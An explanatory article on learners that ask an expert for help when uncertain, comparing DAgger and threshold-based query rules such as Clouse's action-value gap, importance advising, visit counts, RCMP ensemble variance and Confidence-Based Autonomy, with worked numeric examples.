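# Learners That Ask an Expert for Help When Uncertain, and the Thresholds That Decide When They Ask

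## What it means for a learner to ask for help

Some computer programs and robots learn a task with an expert available to help. The learner acts alone when it is confident and asks the expert what to do when it is not. The expert is usually a person, but in many experiments it is a second program that is already good at the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) traces the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. Researchers have since tried it on simulated cars, robot arms and exploring robots. Any such learner needs a way to measure its uncertainty and a rule for how uncertain it must be before it asks. The rule is often a single number, called a threshold, which is hard to choose well.

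### States, actions and policies

Several times a second, a program learning to drive on a three-lane motorway receives a description of its lane, its speed and the distance to the nearest car in each lane. This description is called the state. The program then picks an action, which here means choosing the left, middle or right lane. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means improving that policy.

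It can do so by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a number called the reward after each action, such as +1 for every second of progress and −100 for a crash, and shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward the learner expects after taking a given action in a given state. But a beginner has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, which is dangerous on a motorway.

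A program can also learn from demonstration. An expert drives, the program records each state with the action the expert took there, and it fits a policy to those pairs. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) distinguishes the two approaches by whether the data come from the learner's own experience or from someone else's examples. A learner that asks for help can use both sources and influence which examples it gets.

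### Why a copied policy drifts

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to a fixed set of expert demonstrations and then lets the policy act. Its weakness is that the demonstrations cover only the situations the expert got into. A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car sliding towards the barrier. The learner's first small error puts it in that situation. With so few examples to copy, it is likely to err again, and each error takes it further from the situations in its data.

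A cloned policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this bound. An informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner gets every step wrong from step t onward, it makes T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying the two and summing over every t gives roughly εT²/2 when ε is small. With ε = 0.001, a driver would average about 5 mistakes on a trip of 100 decisions and about 19 on a trip of 200. If mistakes did not affect later states, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

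Ross and his co-authors saw the effect in Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A program learned from a person's driving to choose a steering angle based on the screen image. Training it on more of the person's laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and hardly any showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained to copy an expert kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right up against one.

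Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then drives by its own policy, and the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches. The learner adds these pairs to its existing data, retrains on all of it and drives again. It still makes mistakes, but the data now includes examples of how to recover from them. On the kart track, each round was one lap and produced about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off.

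The theory behind DAgger replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the learner visits and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add over the rest of the trip if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the damage grows only in proportion to T, but if one wrong action can ruin everything after it, u can be as large as T and growth is quadratic again. This is consistent with a proof in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can beat quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert as it goes. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can achieve a low error in the states it visits, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) caution in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that it doesn't cover performance on a finite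 amount of data.

Later theoretical results are more mixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that cloning with a logarithmic loss, a penalty based on the probability the policy gives to the expert's action, can match the linear growth in error with task length once known only for interactive methods, at least for deterministic policies that stay the same from step to step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle instead of a choice among lanes, errors can compound exponentially with task length, even in a stable physical system. Quadratic growth therefore can't be assumed for any particular robot, but it seems safe to say that a copied policy can drift and that more of the same demonstrations may not help.

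DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time. Fifteen laps of the kart track produce about 15,000 images to label, which is about 50 minutes of work at the game's five decisions a second. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, but a program supplied them. The work is also awkward for people. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that, in practice, constant switching between the learner's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts find it difficult to give corrections at all.

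### The ask-or-act loop

The learner probably learned nothing new from most of those 15,000 labels. It could request fewer by asking only in some states. Nearly all the methods that do this share one loop, which Chernova and Veloso (2014) wrote out in full in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*. The learner observes the state and computes an uncertainty score, a number meant to be high where the learner is likely to be wrong. If the score is below the threshold, the learner acts alone. If the score is above it, the learner asks the expert for an action, carries it out, adds the state and the action to its data, and retrains.

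Suppose the driving program is in the middle lane behind a slow lorry, with a car coming up on the left. Its policy gives a probability of 0.55 to the left lane, 0.40 to the middle and 0.05 to the right. A simple uncertainty score is 1 minus the largest probability, here 0.45. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the program asks the expert, who tells it to stay in the middle. It stores the situation with the expert's answer and retrains. The next time something similar happens, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, so the score is 0.20 and the program stays in its lane without asking. If the threshold had been 0.5, the program would not have asked the first time and would have pulled into the path of the car. A threshold of 0.1 would have made it ask again the second time, although its most probable choice was already correct.

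Chernova and Veloso's learner starts with no data, so its initial settings make it ask for help in every state. It becomes more independent as it collects examples, and Chernova and Veloso consider the task learned once the learner can perform it repeatedly without asking. While it waits for an answer, it stands still and keeps reading its sensors, and if the scene changes to one where it is confident, it continues on its own. This requires a task in which the learner can stop and wait, which a car can't do at motorway speed.

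At either extreme of the threshold, the learner is just copying the expert. A learner that never asks has only its fixed demonstrations. One that always asks leaves every decision to the expert, so its data again contain only states the expert reaches. The useful corrections come from thresholds in between, where the learner makes its own mistakes and then asks for help. DAgger avoids this problem because its expert can label a state while the learner's action goes ahead. In its simplest form, DAgger also has nothing to set beyond its underlying learning algorithm, whereas a gate that saves the expert's time adds a threshold that someone has to choose.

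### What a request is for

García and Fernández give two reasons for a learner to take a teacher's advice. One is to learn faster, since the teacher steers it towards promising parts of the task and spares it much trial and error. The other is to avoid immediate harm, by getting a safe action from the teacher when the learner's own choice might be catastrophic.

A learner's uncertainty does not always match the danger of acting without help. On an empty road, a driving program may be evenly split between the left lane and the middle. Either is safe, so asking would teach it a little but protect nobody. Next to a lorry, it may be 90 per cent sure of its action, but a one-in-ten chance of a collision is far too high. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act on computers and through robots, argues that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can undo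 it, but is unacceptable at the same level of uncertainty if it cannot. A fixed threshold on an uncertainty score misses this difference unless the score includes how serious a mistake would be.

There is a rule that does take costs into account. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets it out for agents built on language models, the system should hand a decision to the expert when

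learner's expected loss > expert's expected loss + cost of the request.

Under this rule, the learner makes the decision itself if the expert would do no better, even where its own doubt is greatest. A plain uncertainty threshold approximates this comparison by using a single number to account for both the expert's likely error and the burden of the interruption.

It is hard for a learner to know when to ask for help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, cite earlier findings that human intervention was sometimes unnecessary or even put the robot at a disadvantage. Frequent requests also tire operators, while late ones can come when a failure is no longer fixable. García and Fernández make a similar criticism of a rule from their earlier work, under which the learner asked the teacher for help only once the state was more than a set distance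 from everything the learner knew. By then the advice may come too late.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous states

A learner can be uncertain because it has never seen a state like the current one, or because the expert acted differently in similar states. Chernova and Veloso call the first kind of state unfamiliar and the second ambiguous. A mattress across two lanes is unfamiliar to a driving program that has encountered only cars. Being behind a slow lorry is ambiguous if the expert moved left about half the time and otherwise stayed in the lane. This can happen because the expert is inconsistent, a sensor is noisy, or the expert noticed something the sensors miss, such as the lorry's indicator.

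Researchers usually call doubt epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness or noise in the task and would remain with more of the same data. These terms fit the two kinds of state only loosely. A region can look ambiguous just because it has few examples, and Chernova and Veloso expect more demonstrations to resolve some of these cases.

A learner can face ambiguity without needing help. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that can be picked up by the handle or by the rim. Either grasp works, though an average of the two may fail. A score that measures disagreement among the demonstrated actions will be high here, and the request it triggers will gain the learner almost nothing. So it matters which kind of uncertainty a score measures. Clouse's "Ask For Help" method from the 1990s treated near-equal action values as the sign of confusion, while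 Chernova and Veloso used a separate test for each kind of state.

### Who decides when the expert steps in

In the loop above, the learner decides when to ask for help. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, call this robot-gated learning. In human-gated learning, the expert watches and takes over when they see fit. The best-known method of this kind is HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger.

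A human gate, where a person decides when to step in, needs no uncertainty score. The person can also catch mistakes that the learner makes with complete confidence, which a robot gate, where the learner decides when to ask, would miss. Chernova and Veloso found that their learner needed fewer demonstrations when it chose them than when the teacher did, but that the teacher's corrections of its mistakes were critical to how well it finally drove.

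The drawback is that somebody has to watch all the time. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) criticizes this for tying one expert to one robot, whereas one person can look after several robots that call for help. García and Fernández add that the human-gated methods they reviewed have no rule for the best moment to step in. In a sense there is still a threshold, but it depends on the expert's own judgment.

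When a robot-gated learner hands over control for more than one step, it must also decide when to take control back. Cai and colleagues describe the usual test, in which the expert keeps control until the learner's proposed action comes within a set distance of the expert's, so the designer must choose that distance as well. *BlenDAgger* (2026) makes the handover less abrupt by mixing the person's correction with the robot's own action, and the resulting policies beat HG-DAgger's by at least 30 percentage points on both real-world tasks tested.

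All these arrangements are in current use. Gao and colleagues divide interactive imitation into DAgger-style expert queries, robot-gated requests and human-gated takeover. Their example of a robot-gated method is ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help in states it estimates to be novel or risky. Thresholds control how often it asks, and its success depends on the accuracy of both estimates. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, report that interactive imitation is still rare for multi-fingered robot hands. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) applies robot-gated requests to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements, and identifies the timing of the takeover as a key influence on data quality. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second learning agent to decide when to intervene, make the correction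 and return control, with a human as backup.

Jiang and colleagues report that many working systems still use simple fixed rules to trigger alerts, and they built one such rule as a baseline for their own method. It calls the operator when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds. They found these limits by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the ones that worked best.

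## Asking when action values are close together

A reinforcement learner already has a value for every action it could take, so the uncertainty score that takes the least computation comes from comparing those values. If all the actions in a state have nearly the same value, the learner has no strong reason to prefer any of them, so it seems like a good time to ask. Jeffery Clouse's Ask For Help method uses this idea. Its weakness is that values can also be close because the choice hardly matters.

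### Where action values come from

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. The entries start as guesses, often zero everywhere, and the learner corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The max is the largest value among the actions available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old entry, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the learner adds. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes rewards count for less the further off they are.

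A robot in a maze might earn 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The first time it reaches the goal from a neighbouring square, the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.1. On the next run, when it enters that neighbouring square from a square further back, the entry for this earlier step rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Over many runs, the effect of the reward spreads backwards through the maze. The robot mostly takes the action with the highest value and occasionally tries another at random.

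Taking advice requires little change to the learning algorithm. The learner carries out the expert's action as if it had chosen the action itself, receives the reward and makes the usual update. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) compare advice to particularly lucky exploration. They also found that when action values start high, the learner keeps turning to actions it hasn't tried and is slow to repeat the ones the expert advised, so they used low starting values in their experiments.

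### Clouse's two ways of asking

The method in Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, has two versions, according to the survey by García and Fernández. In uniform asking, the learner spreads its requests evenly over training, and a parameter sets the percentage of steps on which it asks. In uncertainty asking, it makes a request when the highest and lowest values in the current state are closer together than a set width:

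max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) < width

The parameter of uniform asking is easy to understand, since 5 per cent means that the expert answers on 5 steps in every 100. A width of 0.05 does not show how often the learner will ask, but the request rate should fall without anyone adjusting it. In a new table every value is the same, so the gap is zero and the learner asks everywhere. As it finds out which actions are good, the gaps should grow and the requests should stop.

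Stopping the requests saves the expert's time and may also help the learner. In another paper, where an automated teacher of moderate skill trained the learner, Clouse concluded that too much advice may hamper the learner's performance, as da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017) report in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

### What goes wrong in a maze

In mazes, the learner may never stop asking for help. García and Fernández point out that maze states are highly connected, so the true values of the actions in any one state are very similar. They conclude that the gap between these values is not a stable measure of confidence in mazes.

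Suppose the robot is 20 steps from the goal. If it steps towards the goal, it collects its reward on the 20th step, and the correct value of that action is 0.99^19, or about 0.826. If it steps away, it has to step back and arrives on the 22nd step, so the correct value is 0.99^21, or about 0.810. The gap is 0.016, so with a width of 0.05, a robot that has learned the maze perfectly will ask for help here, as will one that has learned nothing.

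The same is true throughout the maze. At n steps from the goal, the correct values of stepping towards it and stepping away differ by γ^(n−1)(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99, this difference is 0.020 right beside the goal, 0.015 at 30 steps and 0.007 at 100 steps. With any width above 0.02, the trained robot asks at every step and never stops. A width of 0.01 would let it stop asking in a small maze, but the designer would need the correct values to know that, and having them would make training unnecessary.

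During training, the robot is most confident by this measure when it has tried only one action. In the square beside the goal, all values start at zero, so the gap is zero and the robot asks. After one success, the value of stepping onto the goal is 0.1 and the others are still zero, so the gap is above 0.05 and the robot stops asking. After 20 successes the value is about 0.88, and if the robot has hardly ever stepped the other way, the gap is nearly as large. As occasional random moves fill in the remaining values, the gap shrinks towards 0.02 and the robot starts asking again.

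The discount factor also affects when the robot asks, although designers choose it for other reasons. With γ = 0.9, the correct gap is 0.19 beside the goal and 0.026 at 20 steps away. A trained robot with a width of 0.05 would act alone within 13 steps of the goal and ask anywhere farther away.

Asking for help in such a maze gains the learner very little, since a wrong step adds only two moves. The gap between action values therefore measures how much the choice of action matters, rather than how well the learner knows which action is best.

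### Hidden ties and changing units

The gap also uses only the highest and lowest action values. Suppose a driving program on a three-lane road gives values of 10 to the left lane, 9.9 to the middle and −50 to the right, where there is another car. The gap is 60, so with any width below 60 the program acts without asking, even though the left and middle values are almost equal. If the estimates are accurate, this does little harm, because the middle lane is only 0.1 worse than the left. But if either estimate could be off by 5, either lane could be the better one, and the program still wouldn't ask, because the right lane, which it would never choose, keeps the gap large.

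Subtracting the second-best value from the best fixes the driving example, where the result is 0.1 and the program asks, but it makes the maze problem worse. In an open grid, going right and then up is often exactly as short as going up and then right. The two best values in a perfectly trained table are then equal, so the robot would ask about a choice that makes no difference.

The right width also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, the best action in each state stays the same, but the gap in the maze grows from 0.016 to 1.6, and with a width of 0.05 the trained robot no longer asks. A width that works in one task therefore can't simply be reused in another. In the experiments below, researchers set thresholds on this same quantity at 0.01 in simulated football, where a goal is worth 1 point, and at values from 20 to 250 in Pac-Man, where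 eating a ghost is worth 200.

### A wide gap as a sign of high stakes

Torrey and Taylor used the gap the other way round. Their expert is a trained program that watches a learner and may give advice only a limited number of times. Under a rule they call importance advising, it does so when

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) ≥ t

where t is a threshold. They credit the measure to Clouse, but they compute it from the expert's values. Since the expert has finished learning, a small gap means that any action will do, and a large one means that a wrong move would be expensive. In Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase, one wrong move can end the game and many others are trivial.

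Clouse's learner asks for help when the gap between its action values is small, while Torrey and Taylor's expert gives advice when the gap between its own action values is large. The two rules are compatible because they use different agents' values. A trained expert's gap mostly reflects how much the choice of action matters, but a half-trained learner's gap also depends on what the learner doesn't yet know.

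In Pac-Man the expert could give advice 1,000 times, roughly half the number of steps in one well-played game. Importance advising did slightly better than giving all the advice at the start, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six pairings of expert and learner. The learner gained more when it announced each action beforehand and the expert gave advice only on mistakes in important states. The gains were smaller in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

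Each of these results depends on a tuned threshold. Torrey and Taylor tried ten values of t for each expert, spread evenly over the range of its gaps, and reported the most effective one for each pairing of expert and learner. In Pac-Man, the best value ranged from 20 to 250 across pairings. Advice at the start has no threshold to tune, so reporting the best of ten probably makes importance advising look slightly better by comparison. Torrey and Taylor list choosing thresholds automatically as future work.

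### The two readings compared

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compares the two readings most directly, also using Pac-Man. The learner first practised alone for 100 games. In one condition it then followed Clouse's rule and asked when its own gap was below 30. In another it asked when its gap was above 50. Amir and colleagues chose both thresholds by experiment.

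Both rules beat learning without advice, but neither differed significantly from the other or from having the expert advise on every step until the budget ran out. The two rules use the gap between the learner's action values in opposite ways. They probably performed about the same because, as Amir and colleagues note, the learner's estimates are noisy, which makes the gap a poor guide to either stakes or doubt.

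Only one method did clearly better, and in that method the expert decided when to help. The expert corrected the learner's mistakes in states where the expert's own gap was above 200. After 200 games with this help, the learner averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best method. But the expert had to look at 72,382 states, compared with 6,359 under the most demanding rule in which the learner asked. That is probably too many for a person to check, though a program could do it.

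Amir and colleagues therefore combined the two. The learner asked for attention, and the expert then decided whether the state was important enough to give advice. When the learner asked because the gap between its action values was large, it scored about as well as it did under constant supervision, and the expert looked at 64,711 states, about a tenth fewer than under constant supervision. When it asked because the gap was small, as in Clouse's rule, it did worse than a learner that asked at random half the time.

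Clouse's rule did poorly in that last result because the test put it at a disadvantage. The learner asked for help where its gap was small, but the expert answered only where the expert's own gap was large, so most requests were bound to go unanswered. In the fairer comparison, where the learner's request was enough to get advice, the rules tied.

Amir and colleagues also doubt that importance is a good guide in tasks where the learner can undo its mistakes, such as mapping new territory. They expect rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity to be more useful there. They may well be right, but Clouse's measure of uncertainty fails in a maze, which is such a task. These tasks seem to need a score that doesn't depend on how far apart the action values are.

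### Counting visits

One such score is the amount of experience the learner has had in a state. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, tried this in Clouse's own maze, a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They counted how many times each program had changed one of its values in a state, and set the probability of advice to

1 − (learner's count) / (expert's count + d)

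up to a ceiling that falls as training goes on. If the learner has 5 updates in a state and the expert has 20, and d is zero, the probability is 0.75, unless the ceiling is lower. The expert in this experiment had trained for only 20 episodes, so it knew some parts of the maze much better than others, and where its count was zero it gave no advice.

In the maze, the learners did about as well as those whose expert gave advice with the same probability everywhere, but they used about a hundredth of the advice. Torrey and Taylor attribute this to the maze having no critical decision points, which lets the expert be less selective. In Mountain Car, learners did better with the counts than without them. The number d, which controls how long the expert keeps helping, worked best at 0 in the maze and at 100 in Mountain Car.

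Da Silva and colleagues gave the count to the learner. It asks for advice with probability

P(ask) = (1 + υ)^(−√n)

where n is the number of times it has visited the state and υ is a scaling parameter, which they set to 0.5. In a new state the learner is certain to ask. After 4 visits the probability is 44 per cent, after 25 it is 13 per cent and after 100 it is under 2 per cent. This takes care of the maze problem. A robot that has crossed a square 100 times will hardly ever ask there, however close the values are. Multiplying the rewards by 100 makes no difference to the formula either.

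Their experiment had no expert at the start. Three learners played simulated football against a goalkeeper from a championship-winning team, and each could ask the other two for advice. A learner that received a request was more likely to answer if it had visited the state often. In one version of the method, it was also more likely to answer if it saw a large gap between the values of the best and worst actions, so this version reused Clouse's measure to estimate the stakes. Each learner could receive advice 1,000 times and give it 1,000 times.

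Over 50 runs of 5,000 episodes, the version that included the gap scored significantly more often than learners without advice from about episode 1,400 to the end, and it used less than 40 per cent of its budget. The version that relied on visits alone did better than no advice for only part of each run, including all episodes after 4,000. Da Silva and colleagues also tested importance advising, with a threshold of 0.01. Between about episodes 100 and 750, learners using it did significantly worse than those without advice and used up their whole budget. The advisers were beginners too, and the gaps between their action values depended heavily on the order in which they had happened to try things. Importance advising seems to need an adviser whose values have settled.

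These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the rule for asking, because no condition kept the answering rule and changed only the asking rule.

The learner no longer has a strict threshold, because its probability of asking falls gradually. Someone still has to choose υ, the budget and the use of a square root. Da Silva and colleagues set υ in preliminary experiments and report that small changes to it made little difference. Nobody has shown the same for Clouse's width.

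A visit count records how often the learner has been in a state, but not what it learned there. A robot that has turned left at the same junction 100 times knows little about turning right. Da Silva and colleagues themselves call the number of visits a very coarse estimate of how good a policy is. Counting also requires states that repeat, and two camera images are almost never identical. In the football experiment, the learners sorted their continuous measurements into coarse bins, which adds bin size as another setting to choose. If the bins are too wide, the learner treats new situations as familiar, and if they are too narrow, it keeps asking for a very long time.

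### Comparing several estimates

A more direct way to check whether a value is reliable is to estimate it several times. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) do this in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with a method called Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP). They object to visit counts because a count may not match the uncertainty of the learner's model and can lead to unnecessary requests.

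RCMP is meant for learners that use a neural network in place of a table. The network takes in a state and puts out a value for each action. In RCMP it has several final layers, called heads, and each head gives its own estimates. The heads start from different random weights and can train on different samples of the data. With little experience of a state, their estimates are scattered. With more, they all move towards the correct value and so towards each other. The score is the variance of the heads' estimates for each action, averaged over the actions:

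μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ var(Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a))

where |A| is the number of actions and h is the number of heads. The learner asks when μ(s) is above a threshold. When it acts alone, it uses the average of the heads.

The robot that is 20 steps from the goal might have two possible actions and five heads estimating their values. Early in training, the heads might put stepping forward at 0.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.0 and 0.6, and stepping back at 0.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7. Both actions average 0.4, so the gap is zero. The variances are 0.144 and 0.120, which average to a score of 0.132. After training, the estimates might be 0.83, 0.82, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.83 for forward and 0.81, 0.81, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.81 for back. The averages are now the correct 0.826 and 0.810, and the score is about 0.00003. Under Clouse's rule with a width of 0.05, the robot would ask for help both times. Under RCMP with a threshold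 of 0.11, it would ask only the first time.

Da Silva and colleagues used a threshold of 0.11 in their first experiment, a small grid with a goal worth 1 and holes worth −1. The expert followed the best possible policy and could demonstrate up to 700 steps. Once the learner's score went over the threshold, the expert kept control until the end of the episode. Over 200 runs, RCMP tied with importance advising for the best performance and beat random advice and no advice. RCMP stopped asking before the budget ran out, while importance advising and random advice used all 700 steps.

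The second experiment used the video game Pong, with a threshold of 0.1 and a trained program as the expert. RCMP did better than all the alternatives and again used less advice. The evidence is weaker, though, because there were 20 runs and the graph shows only 60 per cent confidence intervals. The Pong learner's heads also estimated the value of the whole state, so the uncertainty score did not compare actions. Such a learner may ask for help because it can't predict the game's final score, even when the next move is obvious.

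Da Silva and colleagues fixed both thresholds in advance and give no rule for finding them. The two values, 0.11 and 0.1, are close, but both tasks had rewards of 1 and −1, so this is weak evidence that about 0.1 is a good general setting. Variance is even more sensitive to units than Clouse's gap. Multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies the variance by 10,000, so a threshold of 0.11 would become 1,100. The researchers also had to choose the number of heads, and settled on five. The score spiked suddenly in new situations with two heads and fell smoothly with 100, but every extra head adds parameters to train.

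Averaging the heads' disagreement over all the actions can also make the learner ask for help when the best action is clear. Suppose every head's estimate is about 10 for the left lane and about 5 for the middle, but the estimates for driving into the car on the right range from −40 to −60. The disagreement about the crash dominates the average and can trigger a request.

By 2022, variance among several models was a common measure of uncertainty for requesting advice, but Nuttall (2022), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, notes that it had rarely been compared with other measures. It matters whether a measure compares the models' value estimates or their chosen actions. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) notes that policies that all play a game well tend to choose the same action at critical moments and different actions where the choice matters little. Late in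 training, a learner that asked whenever its heads preferred different actions would therefore make many of its requests in states where it didn't need help. RCMP largely avoids this by comparing value estimates, which can stay almost identical across heads even when the heads prefer different, equally good actions.

None of these scores accounts for the expert's time. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does, by making the request an action that the learner can take in any state, with a fixed penalty.

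## Asking near a classifier's decision boundary or far from past examples

A learner that only copies an expert receives no rewards, so it has no action values to compare. Instead, it has a classifier, a program that sorts states into classes, one for each action the expert might take. Most classifiers also give a confidence, which is usually low near the decision boundary, the line where the predicted action changes. Low confidence is therefore an obvious signal to ask. But a classifier can also give high confidence for a state unlike anything in its data, so Chernova and Veloso make their learner also check how far the state is from past examples.

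### Two tests before acting

Chernova and Veloso call their method Confidence-Based Autonomy, and it works with any classifier that reports a confidence. In each state, the classifier returns an action, its confidence c in that action, and the decision boundary it used. The program also measures d, the straight-line distance from the current state to the nearest state in its data. The learner acts alone only if

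c > τ_conf and d < τ_dist

where τ_conf and τ_dist are the two thresholds. Confidence runs the opposite way to an uncertainty score, so the learner asks when it is too low. A new learner asks in every state because τ_conf starts at infinity and τ_dist at zero. The program recalculates both thresholds whenever it retrains.

The confidence test is meant to catch ambiguous states and the distance test to catch unfamiliar ones. Neither test can catch both. If all the examples of one action lie on a ring around an empty centre, a simple classifier might fit a bell-shaped hill that peaks at their average. That average is the middle of the ring, so confidence is highest where the learner has no data. Chernova and Veloso warn that many classifiers behave this way. Distance alone fails in a region where the expert has turned left and right equally often, because the nearest example is always close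 but doesn't show which way to turn.

The learner asks for help when its distance from the nearest example exceeds τ_dist, which is set at three times the average distance between each example and its nearest neighbour. With 60 examples evenly spaced on a ring of radius 10, neighbours are about 1.05 apart, so the threshold is about 3.1. The centre is 10 away from every example, so the learner asks there. With only 8 examples, neighbours are about 7.7 apart and the threshold is about 23, so the distance threshold would not make the learner ask at the centre, even though no example is nearer than before.

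Unlike a fixed distance, this rule adapts to the scale of the data, but Chernova and Veloso chose the number three and give no derivation for it. If the expert drives the same stretch of road repeatedly, the new examples are nearly identical to old ones and pull the average distance down. The learner then asks for help more readily everywhere, including in sparsely covered regions where it used to act alone.

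Straight-line distance also depends on the scale the designer uses for each part of the state. In the driving task, the state is a lane number and three distances to other cars, each between −25 and 25. Without rescaling, a difference of one lane counts as much as a difference of one unit in the distance to another car, although the lane usually matters far more.

### Where a single confidence threshold fails

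Earlier systems that compared confidence with a threshold, including Dogged Learning, used a single value picked by hand. Chernova and Veloso illustrate three ways this can go wrong.

In the first case, the examples of two actions are separate and the classifier makes no mistakes, but the threshold is so strict that the learner would ask about 28 per cent of the points, all of which it already gets right. In the second case, the examples overlap and the threshold is too lax, so the learner acts without asking in the overlap, where its choice is unreliable.

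The third failure happens when the examples of one action are tightly packed and those of the other are spread out. In the illustration, the threshold suits the first action but puts 42 per cent of the second action's points in the low-confidence region. Suppose the classifier fits a bell curve to each action's examples and reports the height of the curve as its confidence. A curve with a standard deviation of 1 peaks at 0.40, while one with a standard deviation of 4 peaks at only 0.10. With a threshold of 0.12, the learner would ask about every state that belongs to the action with the wider curve.

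A learner with several actions has several boundaries and can have all three problems at once. A stricter threshold helps at one boundary and hurts at another. The data also change with every demonstration, so a threshold that worked in the first hour of training may not work in the second.

### One threshold for each boundary

The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each boundary from the classifier's mistakes. The program trains the classifier on some of the demonstrations and tests it on the rest. The threshold for each boundary is the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers there. If the classifier made no mistakes at a boundary, the threshold is zero, so low confidence never prompts the learner to ask there.

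Suppose a driving program can move left, stay in its lane or move right. During testing, it wrongly chose to move left four times, with confidences of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, so the threshold for moving left is their average, 0.60. It wrongly chose to stay twice, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.90, so the threshold for staying is 0.85. It was never wrong about moving right, so that threshold is zero. On the road, the program moves left with a confidence of 0.70 and moves right with 0.45, but asks for help when its choice is to stay with a confidence of 0.80. With a single threshold of 0.75, it would have asked for help in the first two cases and stayed in its lane in the third.

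The average misses some errors. The wrong left turn at 0.75 and the wrong decision to stay at 0.90 are both above their thresholds, so the program would make the same mistakes again without asking. This always happens with an average, unless all the wrong answers have the same confidence. Using the highest confidence among the mistakes as the threshold would catch every error in the test, but the program would ask more often. Chernova and Veloso prefer the average because one noisy example can't push it very high, but they mention the maximum and the standard deviation as options for a more cautious learner. Someone still has to choose the statistic, though no longer the threshold's value, and that choice largely determines how cautious the learner is.

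The calculation also ignores correct answers. If the classifier is right 100 times with a confidence below 0.85 for every time it is wrong, the learner will ask all 101 times. The calculation doesn't account for the number of tests either. Three correct answers out of three give a threshold of zero, just as 300 out of 300 do, though three answers are very weak evidence. With little data, only the distance test protects the learner from relying on such a threshold.

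In two of the three illustrations, the separate thresholds work as Chernova and Veloso intended. The classifier makes no mistakes, so the thresholds fall to zero and the unnecessary requests stop. In the third, where the examples overlap, confidence is below the thresholds in most of the mixed region. But with bell-shaped curves, confidence falls in every direction from the centre of a class, so the stricter threshold also makes the learner ask on the far side, well away from the overlap. Support vector machines, which place a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, don't have this drawback.

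Calculating the thresholds automatically is most clearly useful when the classifier changes, because someone picking them by hand would have to start again for each classifier. On one dataset, the same rule gave a threshold of 0.825 with one support vector machine and 335.33 with another. All four classifiers tested got at most 0.4 per cent of the points wrong and left about 1 per cent for the expert.

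### The driving experiment

Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated motorway with three lanes and a shoulder on each side. The learner's car travels at a constant 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, so it can avoid them only by changing lanes. The simulator adds noise to the distance measurements and pauses while the learner waits for an answer.

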